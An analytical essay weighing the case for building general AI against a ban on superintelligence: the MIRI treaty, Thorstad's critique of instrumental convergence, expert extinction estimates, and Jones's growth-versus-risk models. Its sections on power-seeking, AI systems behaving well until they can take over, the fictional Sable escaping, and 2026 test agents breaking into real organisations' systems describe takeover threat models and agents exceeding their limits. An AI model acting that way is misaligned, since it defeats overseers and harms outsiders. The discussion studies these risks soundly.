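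Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises Gebru and Torres's argument that twentieth-century eugenicists, who wanted to improve the human stock by controlling who had children, first developed transhumanism, and that the other beliefs grew out of it or alongside it. They think some of the old attitudes survive, especially the habit of ranking people by intelligence. Billionaires who hold some of these beliefs then put large sums into AGI. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from the research institute that Gebru founded, adds that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power.

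Gebru and Torres make a practical argument that doesn't depend on this history. Engineers normally decide what a product is for and test whether it does that safely. They can't do this for a system that is supposed to do everything, because nobody can list all the uses to test. Gebru and Torres also argue that the race for AGI uses a lot of energy and data, and draws money and attention away from more useful research. They want researchers to build "well-defined, well-scoped systems" instead.

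In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan questions whether the label is informative. Some of the people it covers want to build AGI quickly, and others want nobody to build it. The label also fits badly with how some of them spend their money. Jaiswal lists Dustin Moskovitz among the billionaires in the group, but he is a main funder of Coefficient Giving, which has paid for a great many bed nets.

The history also can't show whether AGI would be worth building. A good malaria vaccine would still prevent malaria if a eugenicist had proposed it. But the history can explain why people accepted the goal without much argument, which is a reason to examine the case for it now. The testing problem is more serious. Developers can test a general system on one task at a time, as mathematicians do when they check its proofs, but good results on a hundred tasks don't guarantee safe behaviour on the next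 one.

AGI diverts some resources from better-defined research. AGI companies compete for engineers, computing power and public research grants, which can move between projects more easily than investors' money. Investors would not have given all the money they put into AGI to better-defined research, for the same reason they would not have given it to aid.

### Priority for safety

Some people think AI should be a top priority mainly because it is dangerous. They want society to spend heavily on making it safer, and their view doesn't depend on AI curing anything. On the assumptions above, $1 billion of safety work would do as much good as spending the same amount on the known treatments if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by one in 80,000.

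An extra billion would also achieve more in AI safety than in building AI. It would increase what donors expected to give to AI safety in 2026 by more than half, but raise total AI investment by only a thousandth. Jones takes a version of this view in calling for much higher American spending on reducing AI risk. That call does not support building AI faster, which leaves less time for the safety work to succeed.

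Nobody has measured how much risk a billion dollars of safety research removes, which weakens the case for funding it. Almost any project looks good if its supporters can claim a tiny chance of saving 8 billion people. Safety researchers should at least be able to show progress on smaller questions, such as whether a new test catches AI systems that hide what they are doing.

Safety work is also hard to separate from work that makes AI more powerful. Making a model follow instructions more reliably makes it safer in some ways, but also easier to sell, and the profits can pay for a more powerful model. Gebru and Torres complain that companies call themselves safety organisations while they race to build AGI. A funder can guard against paying for that race by asking whether the work would still be useful if nobody trained a more capable model for five years. Finding dangerous faults in systems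 that people already use would pass that test, but training a larger model to study its safety would not.

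## The proposal to prohibit superintelligence

Some researchers think safety work can't be ready in time however much anyone spends on it, so they want governments to stop everyone from building superintelligence. They accept much of what people who would make building it society's top priority believe, including that it is feasible and would be extraordinarily capable, but they don't think the risk is acceptable.

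The best-known defence of this position is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They mean the title literally. In *The Problem*, MIRI's leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90 percent unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

A shorter appeal has attracted much wider support. The nonprofit Future of Life Institute launched it on 22 October 2025, the date of Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which should last at least until two conditions hold:

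1. The field has reached "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably".
2. The plan to build it has "strong public buy-in".

Even then, the wording doesn't guarantee that the ban will end. It also doesn't specify which scientists count, how many make a consensus, or how to measure buy-in. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that it remains unclear under which conditions countries should relax limits on AI. A ban with vague conditions could last much longer than its supporters intended, or end too early because companies were impatient.

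More than 71,000 people have signed the statement. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists among them the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Prince Harry, the broadcaster Steve Bannon, and the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add very little to output. The signatories don't all share MIRI's fears. The statement's preamble mentions lost jobs and freedoms as well as extinction. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed, says the statement only asks for adequate safety measures and isn't a ban in the usual sense.

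The statement covers only superintelligence, so it would still allow a machine that worked as well as an ordinary professional. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by MIRI researchers (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes stopping sooner, before anyone builds AGI that can automate AI research, because such a system could quickly produce a superintelligence. People could keep using today's AI.

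### How the ban would work

Yudkowsky and Soares take most of their plan from nuclear arms control. Leading countries would sign a treaty to stop AI progress, and inspectors would monitor the specialised chips that training requires. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a hostile review of their book, reports that the plan would bar anyone from owning more than eight of the most advanced chips without oversight. As a last resort, the treaty countries would destroy illegal data centres with "cyberattacks or sabotage or conventional airstrikes", even at the risk of nuclear war. Scott Alexander, who reviewed the book more favourably in his newsletter Astral Codex Ten, points out that arms control normally relies on at least a credible threat of force.

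The website for *If Anyone Builds It* has a draft treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. The numbers in the treaty are best guesses. It measures training by the number of arithmetic operations the computers perform.

| Activity | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Training a model with fewer than 10²² operations | Allowed freely |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Report it first and accept monitoring |
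| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Keeping computing power above that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) together | Only in inspected facilities |

These limits are strict. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, used about four times as much training compute as the treaty would allow. The limit on chips makes the limit on training easier to enforce. At half their top speed, 16 H100s would take about two weeks to perform 10²² operations and four years to perform 10²⁴, so cheating with a small hidden cluster would be slow.

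That protection would weaken if researchers learned to get the same ability from fewer operations, so the treaty would also restrict research into more efficient training, new kinds of AI and faster AI chips, and forbid teaching or publishing the banned parts. Inspectors could demand access to a suspicious site within 24 hours. A country could leave with a year's notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters, and other countries could still attack its facilities if it tried to build superintelligence.

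Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months, so both countries would have to lead the agreement. They admit that the political will doesn't exist and that the agreement would have drawbacks, including the loss of useful AI. Alexander doesn't doubt that the major countries could enforce a ban once they agreed on one, but he complains that the book has much less on how to get them to agree.

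### Does training fix a system's aims?

The argument that superintelligence would kill everyone has four steps:

1. Training doesn't fix a system's aims precisely.
2. For many different aims, it is useful to have power and to stay switched on.
3. A system much more capable than people could defeat them.
4. People could never undo the loss.

David Thorstad, the philosopher who doubts Good's intelligence explosion, also examines this argument in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He concludes that the argument's supporters haven't shown that AI would seek anything like enough power to cause a catastrophe.

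An AI model's aims come from an automatic process that adjusts billions of numbers until the model behaves well in training. Engineers don't write the aims down, and nobody can work them out from the numbers afterwards. MIRI compares this with evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but left them with a taste for sugar and fat. That taste helped people choose good food until they invented junk food.

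AI researchers have seen small versions of this problem. They rewarded one system for seeing few dry tomato plants, and it learned to put a bucket over its head instead of watering them. They trained another to open chests with keys, but when there were plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests.

Thorstad accepts these examples but thinks they prove too little. A system that cared slightly too much about green tea would be misaligned but harmless. The argument works only if a system gives human survival far too little weight, or values something else so much that human survival hardly matters by comparison. He also thinks language models are less likely to misunderstand people so badly. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the search for a cancer cure, and it refused for sensible moral reasons.

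GPT-4o's answer shows that it could recognise a terrible plan, but not that it would avoid one when acting. A job applicant can likewise explain why theft is wrong and still steal from the till. MIRI's *The Problem* is not a reply to Thorstad, but it makes the same point, that a system can pass an ethics test without having human values.

Thorstad argues more convincingly that a system trained on a very wide range of situations has fewer ways to pick up the wrong aim, much as people with wide experience do. This seems right for situations that resemble the training, but MIRI is worried about one that developers can't rehearse, in which the system could take over. Developers can only test how the system behaves when it can't take over, and a system with bad aims would have a reason to behave well until it could.

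### Would it seek power?

A system that wants to cure cancer can do more with extra money and computers, and it can't do anything if somebody switches it off. The same goes for a system that wants to prove theorems or sell shoes. The idea that very different aims lead to the same useful means is called instrumental convergence. Thorstad separates three claims that people often treat as one:

- Power would help many systems achieve their aims.
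- Many systems are likely to seek power.
- Many systems are likely to seek so much power that humanity would permanently lose control.

The argument that superintelligence could cause human extinction needs the claim about permanent loss of control, as well as the point that power is useful. Thorstad says that money would help him with many of his aims, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

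Some researchers have tried to prove that AI would tend to seek power. In the attempt that Thorstad examines, from 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues define the power that an agent has in a situation *s* as:

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × the average of (*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*))

*R*(*s*) is the reward for being in the situation now, and *V*(*s*) is the most reward the agent could collect in total from now on. The average is over all the goals the agent might have. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and the fraction in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. So an agent has power if it is in a good position to achieve whatever goal it turns out to have.

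Suppose an agent can either shut down, which leads to one permanent outcome, or enter a room where it can choose any of three others. Its goal gives the four outcomes the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order. Shutting down is best in only six of the 24 possible orders, so most of the possible goals favour staying on. On average the agent can get 3.75 in the room and 2.5 by shutting down, and the formula gives the same two numbers for its power.

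Thorstad answers by supposing that the agent can't shut down but can enter Dreamland, an imaginary place it can never leave, where it can choose among many harmless activities, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has ten outcomes and the room still has three, the best outcome is in Dreamland for 10 out of every 13 possible rankings of the outcomes. By Turner's reasoning, most AI systems would then enter Dreamland and stay there, so the danger would be easy to remove. If this conclusion seems absurd, the mistake is using a count of possible goals to predict which goals a trained system will have. Similarly, a decently raised person is likely to help an old lady across the road, even though there are more ways to harm her.

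This is a convincing objection to using the theorem as a forecast. A more basic limitation is that a system could avoid being switched off without taking over the world. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that it would also gather resources at everyone else's expense.

MIRI has a better argument, which doesn't depend on counting goals. Companies want AI that can finish long, difficult jobs, so they train it to get around obstacles. An operator who switches the system off or gives it a new aim is also an obstacle. Training a system to be useful could therefore teach it to resist control.

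However, people finish long jobs without attacking everyone who interrupts them, and companies can reward a system for stopping when told to. So the argument about power depends on the earlier one about training. If developers can make a system care reliably about more than its job, it has reasons to hold back, as Thorstad does with the bank.

Thorstad may also be asking for too much. He looks for evidence that a wide range of systems would seek catastrophic power, but one such system might be enough to cause a catastrophe. If companies trained 100 systems and each had an independent 1 percent chance of seeking such power, the chance that at least one would do so is 63 percent. Real systems wouldn't be independent, because companies use similar methods. The well-behaved systems might also help people stop the dangerous one.

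### Could it win, and would the loss be permanent?

MIRI compares a superintelligence to at least a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times faster than humans. Each would do nearly 200 years of thinking in a week. MIRI expects such a system to beat humanity as easily as a modern army would beat a medieval one.

MIRI concedes that slow experiments would limit the system, as they would limit Amodei's virtual biologists. This should give little reassurance to people who expect AI to deliver a century of medical progress in a decade, because a system that could get around these delays in medicine could probably get around some of them in weapons research too.

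People would start with almost all the factories, power stations and weapons, but they may not keep this large advantage. In his Astral Codex Ten review, Alexander expects investors to compete to build automated factories for AI to run, so AI might not have to seize them.

Alexander disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares mainly about how suddenly the danger would appear. In their story, an AI called Sable becomes much more capable when its makers run it on more chips with a new technique, then escapes and eventually wipes out humanity. Alexander complains that they seem to have invented the technique to get the sudden jump their argument depends on. He expects many competing systems to improve over years, which would give developers some time to notice early failures and correct them. Even so, he says only that he puts the chance of disaster below 25 percent.

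Unlike extinction, some ways of losing control might not be permanent. Thorstad cites the philosopher Adam Bales, who argues that several kinds of disempowerment would fall well short of an existential catastrophe. Humanity might end up like a modern royal family, comfortable and mostly ignored. But a system that protected its own aims would have a reason to make its control last. This is why MIRI rejects trial and error, which is how engineers have made most technologies safe.

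### Putting a number on the risk

The argument works only if all four steps hold, so the chance that it works is the product of each step's chance of holding, given that the earlier steps hold.

| Chance of each step | Chance of all four |
|---|---|
| 97.5 percent | 90 percent |
| 80 percent | 41 percent |
| 56 percent | 10 percent |
| 32 percent | 1 percent |

MIRI's figure of more than 90 percent requires near certainty about every step, which is hard to justify when experts disagree this much. But it's also hard to get the total very low. Suppose somebody gives each step 80 percent, then lowers the step about power to 5 percent after reading Thorstad. The total falls from 41 percent to 2.6 percent, which is still a frightening chance of extinction.

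Thorstad argues that nobody has established the claim about power, not that it is false. He wants the case for AI risk to be as strong as the policies based on it, which is reasonable to ask of people who want a ban enforced by air strikes. But people who want society to pay for the machine also have to show that its risk is acceptable, and they can't do that just by pointing out that nobody has proved it would be deadly.

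Experts give very different estimates, partly because they are answering different questions. Scher and colleagues report the survey's figures and those given by Bengio and Amodei, and MIRI reports the rest.

| Who | Estimate | What it is an estimate of |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers at top AI conferences, 2023 survey | 38 percent of them gave at least a 10 percent chance | An outcome that is "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)", if AI can outperform people at all tasks |
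| Yoshua Bengio, 2023 | 20 percent | AI "turns out catastrophic" |
| Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, 2023 | 10 to 90 percent | An extinction-level catastrophe from superintelligence |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10 percent | AI wipes out humanity within 20 years |
| Geoffrey Hinton, April 2024 | More than 50 percent | "The existential threat" |
| Dario Amodei | 10 to 25 percent | Something goes catastrophically wrong for human civilisation |
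| MIRI's leaders | More than 90 percent | Extinction, without an aggressive response |

The survey is the only one of these in which many people answered the same question, but its wording is loose. The "e.g." allows respondents to count a worldwide dictatorship as well as extinction. The question also assumes that AI has already surpassed people at everything, so the answers don't account for the chance that this never happens. People who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply. And people who are good at building AI aren't necessarily good at forecasting the end of the world, since nobody has had practice at it.

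Most of the estimates with dates are from 2023, well before general systems began solving famous open problems in mathematics. They are best read as evidence that many well-informed people take the danger seriously, and shouldn't be averaged into a single number.

Even a 10 percent chance of killing everyone would be very high. With 8 billion people alive, it means 800 million deaths on average, as many as cancer causes in 80 years. Scher and colleagues point out that governments already take strict precautions against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and far less deadly, such as those in the nuclear industry. But a ban would save those 800 million lives only if people used the extra time to make superintelligence safer, which MIRI thinks could take several generations of researchers.

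### The break-ins of 2026

In 2026, AI agents that were being tested by their developers broke into real organisations' computer systems. These cases are better evidence than a chatbot's statements about what it would do, because the agents took real actions that affected outsiders.

The break-ins show that developers can't yet rely on their agents to stay within the limits of a test, or on the test to contain them. They also show that the agents were capable enough to do damage. The break-ins support the claim that training doesn't precisely determine a system's behaviour, and they weaken Thorstad's reassurance about GPT-4o.

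These cases are much weaker evidence that AI agents seek power. If developers ask an agent to break into a practice system and it breaks into a real one, it may have pursued its task too far or misunderstood where the task ended. That is more like the robot with the bucket on its head than an attempt to rule the world. Evidence of power-seeking would have to show an agent gathering resources or avoiding shutdown for some further purpose, preferably in many different tasks.

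The break-ins are also almost no evidence of whether AI could defeat humanity, because an organisation with poor security is a much easier opponent than several governments that know they are under attack. So the cases should raise estimates of the risk of accidents and serious cyberattacks quite a lot, and estimates of the risk of extinction less.

Both sides can also explain why people discovered the break-ins. On Alexander's gradual view, clumsy early systems will get caught, which gives people time to respond. MIRI can answer that a more capable system wouldn't get caught. That may be true, but then neither a year with break-ins nor a year without them would be much evidence against MIRI's view. A fairer test is whether developers can prevent this kind of failure in the next, more capable systems and show outsiders that they have.

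### Is general intelligence good for survival?

MIRI assumes that superintelligence would be wonderful if it had the right aims. Klotz (2026) doubts this in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, arguing that general intelligence hasn't yet proved its worth over the long periods that matter in evolution. Horseshoe crabs have existed for more than 450 million years and sharks for more than 400 million, without anything like general intelligence. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years and already threatens its own survival.

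Klotz thinks general intelligence may be the only survival strategy that creates existential threats to the species that has it, so he expects a well-aligned AGI to bring the same danger. He thinks this uncertainty creates a duty of caution, but he doesn't want to abandon AI research.

The comparison with horseshoe crabs is unfair because it compares a single species with whole groups of related species, which last longer. It also picks out groups that survived, although countless species without general intelligence have died out. Humanity's short history shows only that humans are a young species, and nobody can estimate how long generally intelligent species tend to last from one example that is still alive.

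Intelligence can also remove threats such as asteroids and viruses, as Moravec argued. Cyanobacteria have survived for about three billion years, but most people want more from life than the survival of their species.

Klotz's argument is stronger on dangers that don't come from misalignment. Nuclear weapons are dangerous even though they do what their owners intend. An AGI that obeyed its users perfectly could help some of them design new weapons, so solving alignment wouldn't by itself satisfy the condition of acceptable risk.

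### Public consent

The Future of Life Institute's demand for public buy-in would matter even if scientists agreed that the risk was small, because the people who might die would still not have agreed to take that risk. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom insists on informed consent. He concedes that requiring it from everyone on Earth would amount to a permanent ban, so he wants consent from a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence.

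Haggstrom is answering the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argues that everyone alive today will die without superintelligence and so compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. The comparison also supports Haggstrom's position, because a surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, even if the operation is that person's best chance of survival.

There is some evidence about what the public wants, but it falls well short of Haggstrom's standard. Hardin reports an American poll that the Future of Life Institute released with its statement. In the poll, 64 percent of respondents thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73 percent wanted robust regulation, and 5 percent supported the current unregulated development.

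Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", but that doesn't follow, because the 95 percent includes people who had no opinion and people who would accept a race with some rules. The relevant figure is the 64 percent, a clear majority. The institute campaigns for the ban, though, and its press release summarises the answers without quoting the questions. People would probably answer a question that mentioned extinction differently from one that mentioned a cure for cancer. The poll also came before the break-ins of 2026 and covered only the United States, which has about 4 percent of the world's people.

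Informed consent also requires people to understand what they are agreeing to. Shortly before the book came out, Astral Codex Ten reported that 66 percent of Americans had never used ChatGPT and 20 percent had never heard of it. Haggstrom is guessing, though confidently, that most people would turn down living to 1,000 if it came with even a small risk of an AI apocalypse.

One objection is that nobody has consented to delay either. Somebody with a fatal illness might accept a considerable risk for the chance of a cure, and a ban would take that chance away without their consent. Each patient can accept or refuse an operation, but people can't choose individually whether to face the risk of superintelligence, because everyone shares the danger if anyone builds it. Some people will therefore have to live with a choice they opposed, whether or not superintelligence is banned.

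Delay does need a justification too, and so does enforcing it. Under the *If Anyone Builds It* draft treaty, countries could attack data centres in a state that had never signed. But delaying and building are still not equal choices, because people could decide to build the machine after a ten-year delay, whereas nobody would be left to choose differently if it killed everyone. Those who died during the delay would never benefit from the machine. The chance to decide later is a good reason to delay if waiting is likely to reduce the danger, but a much weaker one if it isn't.

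## Jones's model of growth against extinction risk

How much extinction risk is acceptable depends partly on what people would gain by taking it. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones calculates risk cutoffs for AI that would make the economy grow much faster. A risk cutoff is the highest probability of catastrophe at which building AI is still worthwhile under a given model. Jones uses the cutoffs to study which assumptions raise or lower them, not to give a verdict on AI.

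In Jones's model, AI either kills everyone or raises annual growth in consumption per person (what people buy and use) from 2 percent to 10 percent. At that optimistic rate, consumption per person doubles in about seven years instead of thirty-five.

### What extra money is worth

The working-paper version, Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), uses a standard utility function, which is a formula for how much good people get from what they consume:

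*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*^(1−γ) ÷ (1−γ)

Here *c* is consumption per person, in units of today's American average of about $40,000 a year. Death counts as zero, and the constant *ū* makes life better than death. The curvature, γ (gamma), sets how quickly an extra dollar does less good as consumption rises. When consumption doubles, an extra dollar does half as much good if γ is 1, a quarter as much if γ is 2, and an eighth as much if γ is 3. When γ is 1, the formula becomes *ū* + log *c* (with the natural logarithm), which economists call log utility.

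To find *ū*, Jones uses the value of a year of life. If a 40-year-old's life is worth $10 million and she has 40 years left, each year is worth $250,000, or about six times average consumption. In the model, this value is the utility of a year divided by the good that an extra dollar does, as a multiple of consumption:

*v*(*c*) = *u*(*c*) ÷ (*u*′(*c*) × *c*)

At today's consumption this equals *u*(1), so a year of life today has a utility of 6 whatever the curvature γ is. The value of γ matters once people get richer.

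| Consumption | Utility if γ is 1 | Utility if γ is 2 | Utility if γ is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Twice today's | 6.7 | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| Ten times today's | 8.3 | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| Infinite | Infinite | 7 | 6.5 |

With a γ of 2, infinite wealth would raise the value of a life from 6 to 7, and death would reduce it to 0. Somebody with these preferences shouldn't accept more than a one in seven chance of dying in exchange for infinite wealth.

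### Running AI for a few years

In Jones's first set-up, society chooses how many years to run AI and then switches it off. Each year of running it adds 10 percent to consumption and carries the same small chance of extinction. For simplicity, he assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once and that consumption then stays at its new level.

Another year is worth it as long as the growth it brings exceeds the yearly risk multiplied by the value of a year of life. So society should stop when:

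*v*(*c*) = yearly growth ÷ yearly risk

If the yearly risk is 1 percent, the right-hand side is 10. The value of a year of life starts at 6 and rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money. With γ of 2, this value equals 7*c* − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is 57 percent higher than today. Consumption takes four and a half years to grow that much, and the total extinction risk over that time is 4 percent.

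With log utility, the value of a year of life rises so slowly that society should keep the AI running for 40 years. Consumption would grow 55-fold, and the chance of extinction would be one in three. But if the yearly risk is 2 percent, the right-hand side is 5, which is below 6, so society should never switch the AI on, even with log utility. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up", so this set-up is better for showing how sensitive the answer is than for choosing a number of years.

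### A single gamble

The second set-up has no off switch. Society adopts AI permanently or not at all, and the only risk comes at the moment of adoption. Jones doesn't have to guess the risk, because he can solve for the cutoff, δ*. At the cutoff, welfare with AI, after allowing for extinction, equals welfare without it:

(1 − δ*) × welfare with AI = welfare without AI

Welfare is the sum of utility over all future years, with each year weighted less than the one before. In Jones's baseline, the weight falls by 2 percent a year. Half of this is a discount on the future, after allowing for births, and the other half is the assumed death rate of 1 percent a year.

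With γ of 2, utility is 7 − 1/*c*. A steady 7 a year adds up to 7 ÷ 0.02 = 350, which is what welfare would be if everyone were infinitely rich from the start. The part to subtract, 1/*c*, shrinks faster when consumption grows faster:

Without AI: 350 − 1 ÷ (0.02 + 0.02) = 350 − 25 = 325

With AI: 350 − 1 ÷ (0.02 + 0.10) = 350 − 8.3 = 341.7

δ* = 1 − 325 ÷ 341.7 = 4.9 percent

Jones also calculates the cutoffs for a "singularity", in which consumption immediately becomes infinite, and for an AI that halves the death rate as well.

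| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the deaths | Infinite consumption and half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log utility) | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

With log utility (γ = 1), any risk of extinction short of certainty would be worth taking for infinite consumption. Jones finds that unappealing, which is one reason to doubt that γ is as low as 1.

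Jones's slides from July 2025 summarise the 2024 paper with rounder numbers. They give a cutoff of 33 percent for log utility, "2% or less" for γ of 2 or 3, and 25 percent for γ of 3 if AI halves the death rate. The "2% or less" matches the working paper's result for γ of 3 but not its 4.9 percent for γ of 2. With either figure, faster growth alone justifies only a small risk when γ is 2 or more. In *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, the LessWrong writer harsimony (2024) puts people's measured γ at around 1.5. Jones's formula gives a cutoff of about 10 percent for that value.

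These cutoffs are well below many of the risk estimates AI researchers have given. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent and γ at 2 can't justify building the machine by economic growth, however fast.

### Why a longer life changes the answer

Halving the death rate in the model would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200. With γ of 3, this would raise the cutoff from 1.9 to 26.5 percent, whereas infinite consumption barely raises it.

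Extra money improves years that are already good, and when γ is above 1 there is a limit to how good a year can be. Living longer doesn't run into that limit, because each extra year is worth as much as the others. Jones's slides sum up the choice as "Each person dies from cancer or dies from A.I.", since the gain from longer lives and the loss from extinction are both counted in years of life.

Most of the new cutoff comes from the lower death rate. When the death rate falls from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, the model discounts later years at 1.5 percent a year instead of 2 percent, which raises the total value of the future by a third. A one in four chance of losing everything would exactly cancel that gain, because 3/4 × 4/3 = 1.

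This makes medicine the strongest part of the case for building general AI in Jones's model. But he assumes that deaths halve on the first day, which the weak links in drug testing would prevent. Even if deaths halved only after twenty years, the cutoff for γ of 2 would still be about 23 percent. The cutoff also depends on what would happen without AI. If ordinary medicine were about to cut the death rate by a quarter anyway, the cutoff would fall from 29 percent to 18.5 percent.

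### People not yet born

Jones's welfare sum includes future generations, but his baseline cutoffs don't depend on them. A person-affecting view counts only people who exist now or will exist whatever society chooses, and it gives the same cutoffs if those people discount their own future by 1 percent a year. Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* starts from such a view and often accepts high risks.

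An impersonal view also counts possible people whose existence depends on the choice, and giving them more weight can raise or lower the cutoff. Jones tries a much lower discount rate, with γ of 2 and infinite consumption. If AI does not improve health, the cutoff falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent because extinction would destroy a more valuable future, and it approaches zero as discounting disappears. But if AI halves the death rate, the cutoff rises from 30 to 91 percent.

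The 91 percent figure comes from population growth. Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so fewer deaths permanently raise annual population growth by half a percentage point. After a thousand years there would be nearly 150 times as many people as otherwise. Jones argues that his conclusion doesn't depend on this growth. If the number of births per year stayed constant and everyone lived twice as long, the population would level off at twice the size, and a planner who didn't discount the future would still accept up to a 50 percent risk. This argument assumes that a doubled population is twice as good, which many people would dispute.

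harsimony tests how much this matters by supposing that AI raises population growth from 1 percent a year to 2. Counting every extra person equally gives a cutoff of 52 percent, while a formula in which extra people add less and less gives 8 percent. The post also warns about taking such gambles more than once. A society that accepted a 29 percent risk at five successive turning points would have only an 18 percent chance of surviving them all.

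Jones also mentions that his planner regards a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Some readers will reject this assumption because, in the second case, the survivors could rebuild and have children. Anyone who thinks this makes extinction much worse would want a lower cutoff.

### Who would take the gamble

The model has a single planner who chooses for everyone, but people differ in how much risk they will accept. Jones suggests in SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?* that the entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. For example, a founder with log utility would accept a 30 percent chance that everyone dies in exchange for 10 percent growth, about six times the highest chance that someone with γ of 2 would accept.

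Poorer people may also be more willing to gamble, because extra money does them more good. When γ is 2, the cutoff for someone who lives on half the American average is 10 percent instead of 4.9 percent.

But the formula doesn't work for much poorer people. With γ of 2, utility falls below zero when consumption drops under a seventh of the American average, or about $5,700 a year. Taken literally, the formula implies that a typical person in sub-Saharan Africa, where income is about $2,000 a head, would be better off dead. That is absurd, so a formula Jones fitted to average Americans can't be used to decide for the whole world. Jones also assumes that everyone's consumption grows at the same rate. If most of the gains went to people who were already rich, the acceptable risk would be much lower, because the gains would do less good.

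### Waiting for a lower risk

Jones's 2024 model treats extinction risk from AI as fixed, but the risk may depend on how fast people build AI. *The Economics of p(doom)* includes a case in which faster growth makes extinction more likely. When the curvature of utility is above 1, the paper's planner tolerates very little risk, however much AI speeds up growth.

*'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (Houlden, 2024) looks at what waiting could achieve. It first changes a detail of Jones's set-up in which society runs AI for a number of years. Jones assumes that growth stops when the AI is switched off. Houlden lets the economy keep growing at 2 percent without AI and spreads the risk over time. With almost log utility and a yearly risk of 1 percent, the best running time falls from 37 years to 15, which cuts the total risk from about 31 percent to 14 percent. In another case, a planner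 who would have run the AI for a while under Jones's assumption no longer switches it on.

Houlden then considers a six-month pause before starting an AI that would bring 30 percent growth and a 1 percent yearly risk. The pause gives safety researchers time to lower the yearly risk to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. Houlden finds that the pause raises welfare only when curvature is low and either the discount rate is low or the risk falls to 0.9 percent. In the other cases, delaying growth lowers welfare by more than the extra safety raises it.

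Houlden also calculated the best length for a pause if the yearly risk falls by 10 or 20 percent for each year of waiting. The original results favoured no pause in many cases. In August 2025 Houlden announced that the code had mistakenly found local instead of global optima. A long pause can be best even when a short one is worse than none, and a program that tries only small changes will miss the long one. The corrected code finds that pausing is best in some further cases, so the original table is not reliable evidence against a pause.

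In Jones's single-gamble model, with γ of 2, 10 percent growth and a 4 percent risk, delaying AI for a year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk below about 3.9 percent. If AI would also halve the death rate, the delay would have to lower the risk below about 3.4 percent, because people would die while waiting for AI. These are small improvements, so this version favours pausing more than Houlden's six-month results do. But Houlden points out that time alone doesn't make AI safer, so somebody has to use the pause for safety research.

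### Paying for a lower risk

In his paper on safety spending, Jones assumes that someone will build advanced AI and asks how much to spend on making it less dangerous. He begins with COVID, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of a year's output in response to a disease with a death rate of about 0.3 percent. Many experts think the danger from AI is at least that large. Jones doesn't claim that 4 percent was the right amount, so he builds a model to work out a better answer.

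In the model, a typical American divides her income between consumption and safety for ten years, then faces a one-time risk of extinction. That risk is 1 percent if nobody spends anything on safety. Unlimited spending could remove half of it, and spending equal to one year's output would remove a quarter. Jones counts only the rest of that person's life, and sets γ at 2.

In the model, the best plan is to spend 15.8 percent of output on safety every year. Over ten years, this adds up to about 1.6 years' output and lowers the extinction risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Changing one assumption changes this result considerably.

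| What changes | Best yearly spending, as a share of output |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 15.8% |
| The risk without spending is 0.5%, not 1% | 8.3% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable, not half | 5.9% |
| A year's output removes a fifth of the removable risk, not half | 7.2% |
| The danger comes in 20 years, not 10 | 10.2% |
| Future people count too, as many as are alive now | 29.5% |

Jones runs simulations that vary these assumptions at random, and in about 65 percent of them it is best to spend at least 1 percent of output on reducing the risk. When he raises the upper limit on the risk without spending from 2 to 10 percent, the average optimal share of output rises from 8.1 to 20.7 percent.

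Jones's rough calculation shows why the best amount of safety spending was zero in some runs. In the baseline, the first dollar buys about three dollars' worth of protection. If spending worked only a fifth as well, the first dollar would buy 60 cents' worth, and people would do better to keep their money.

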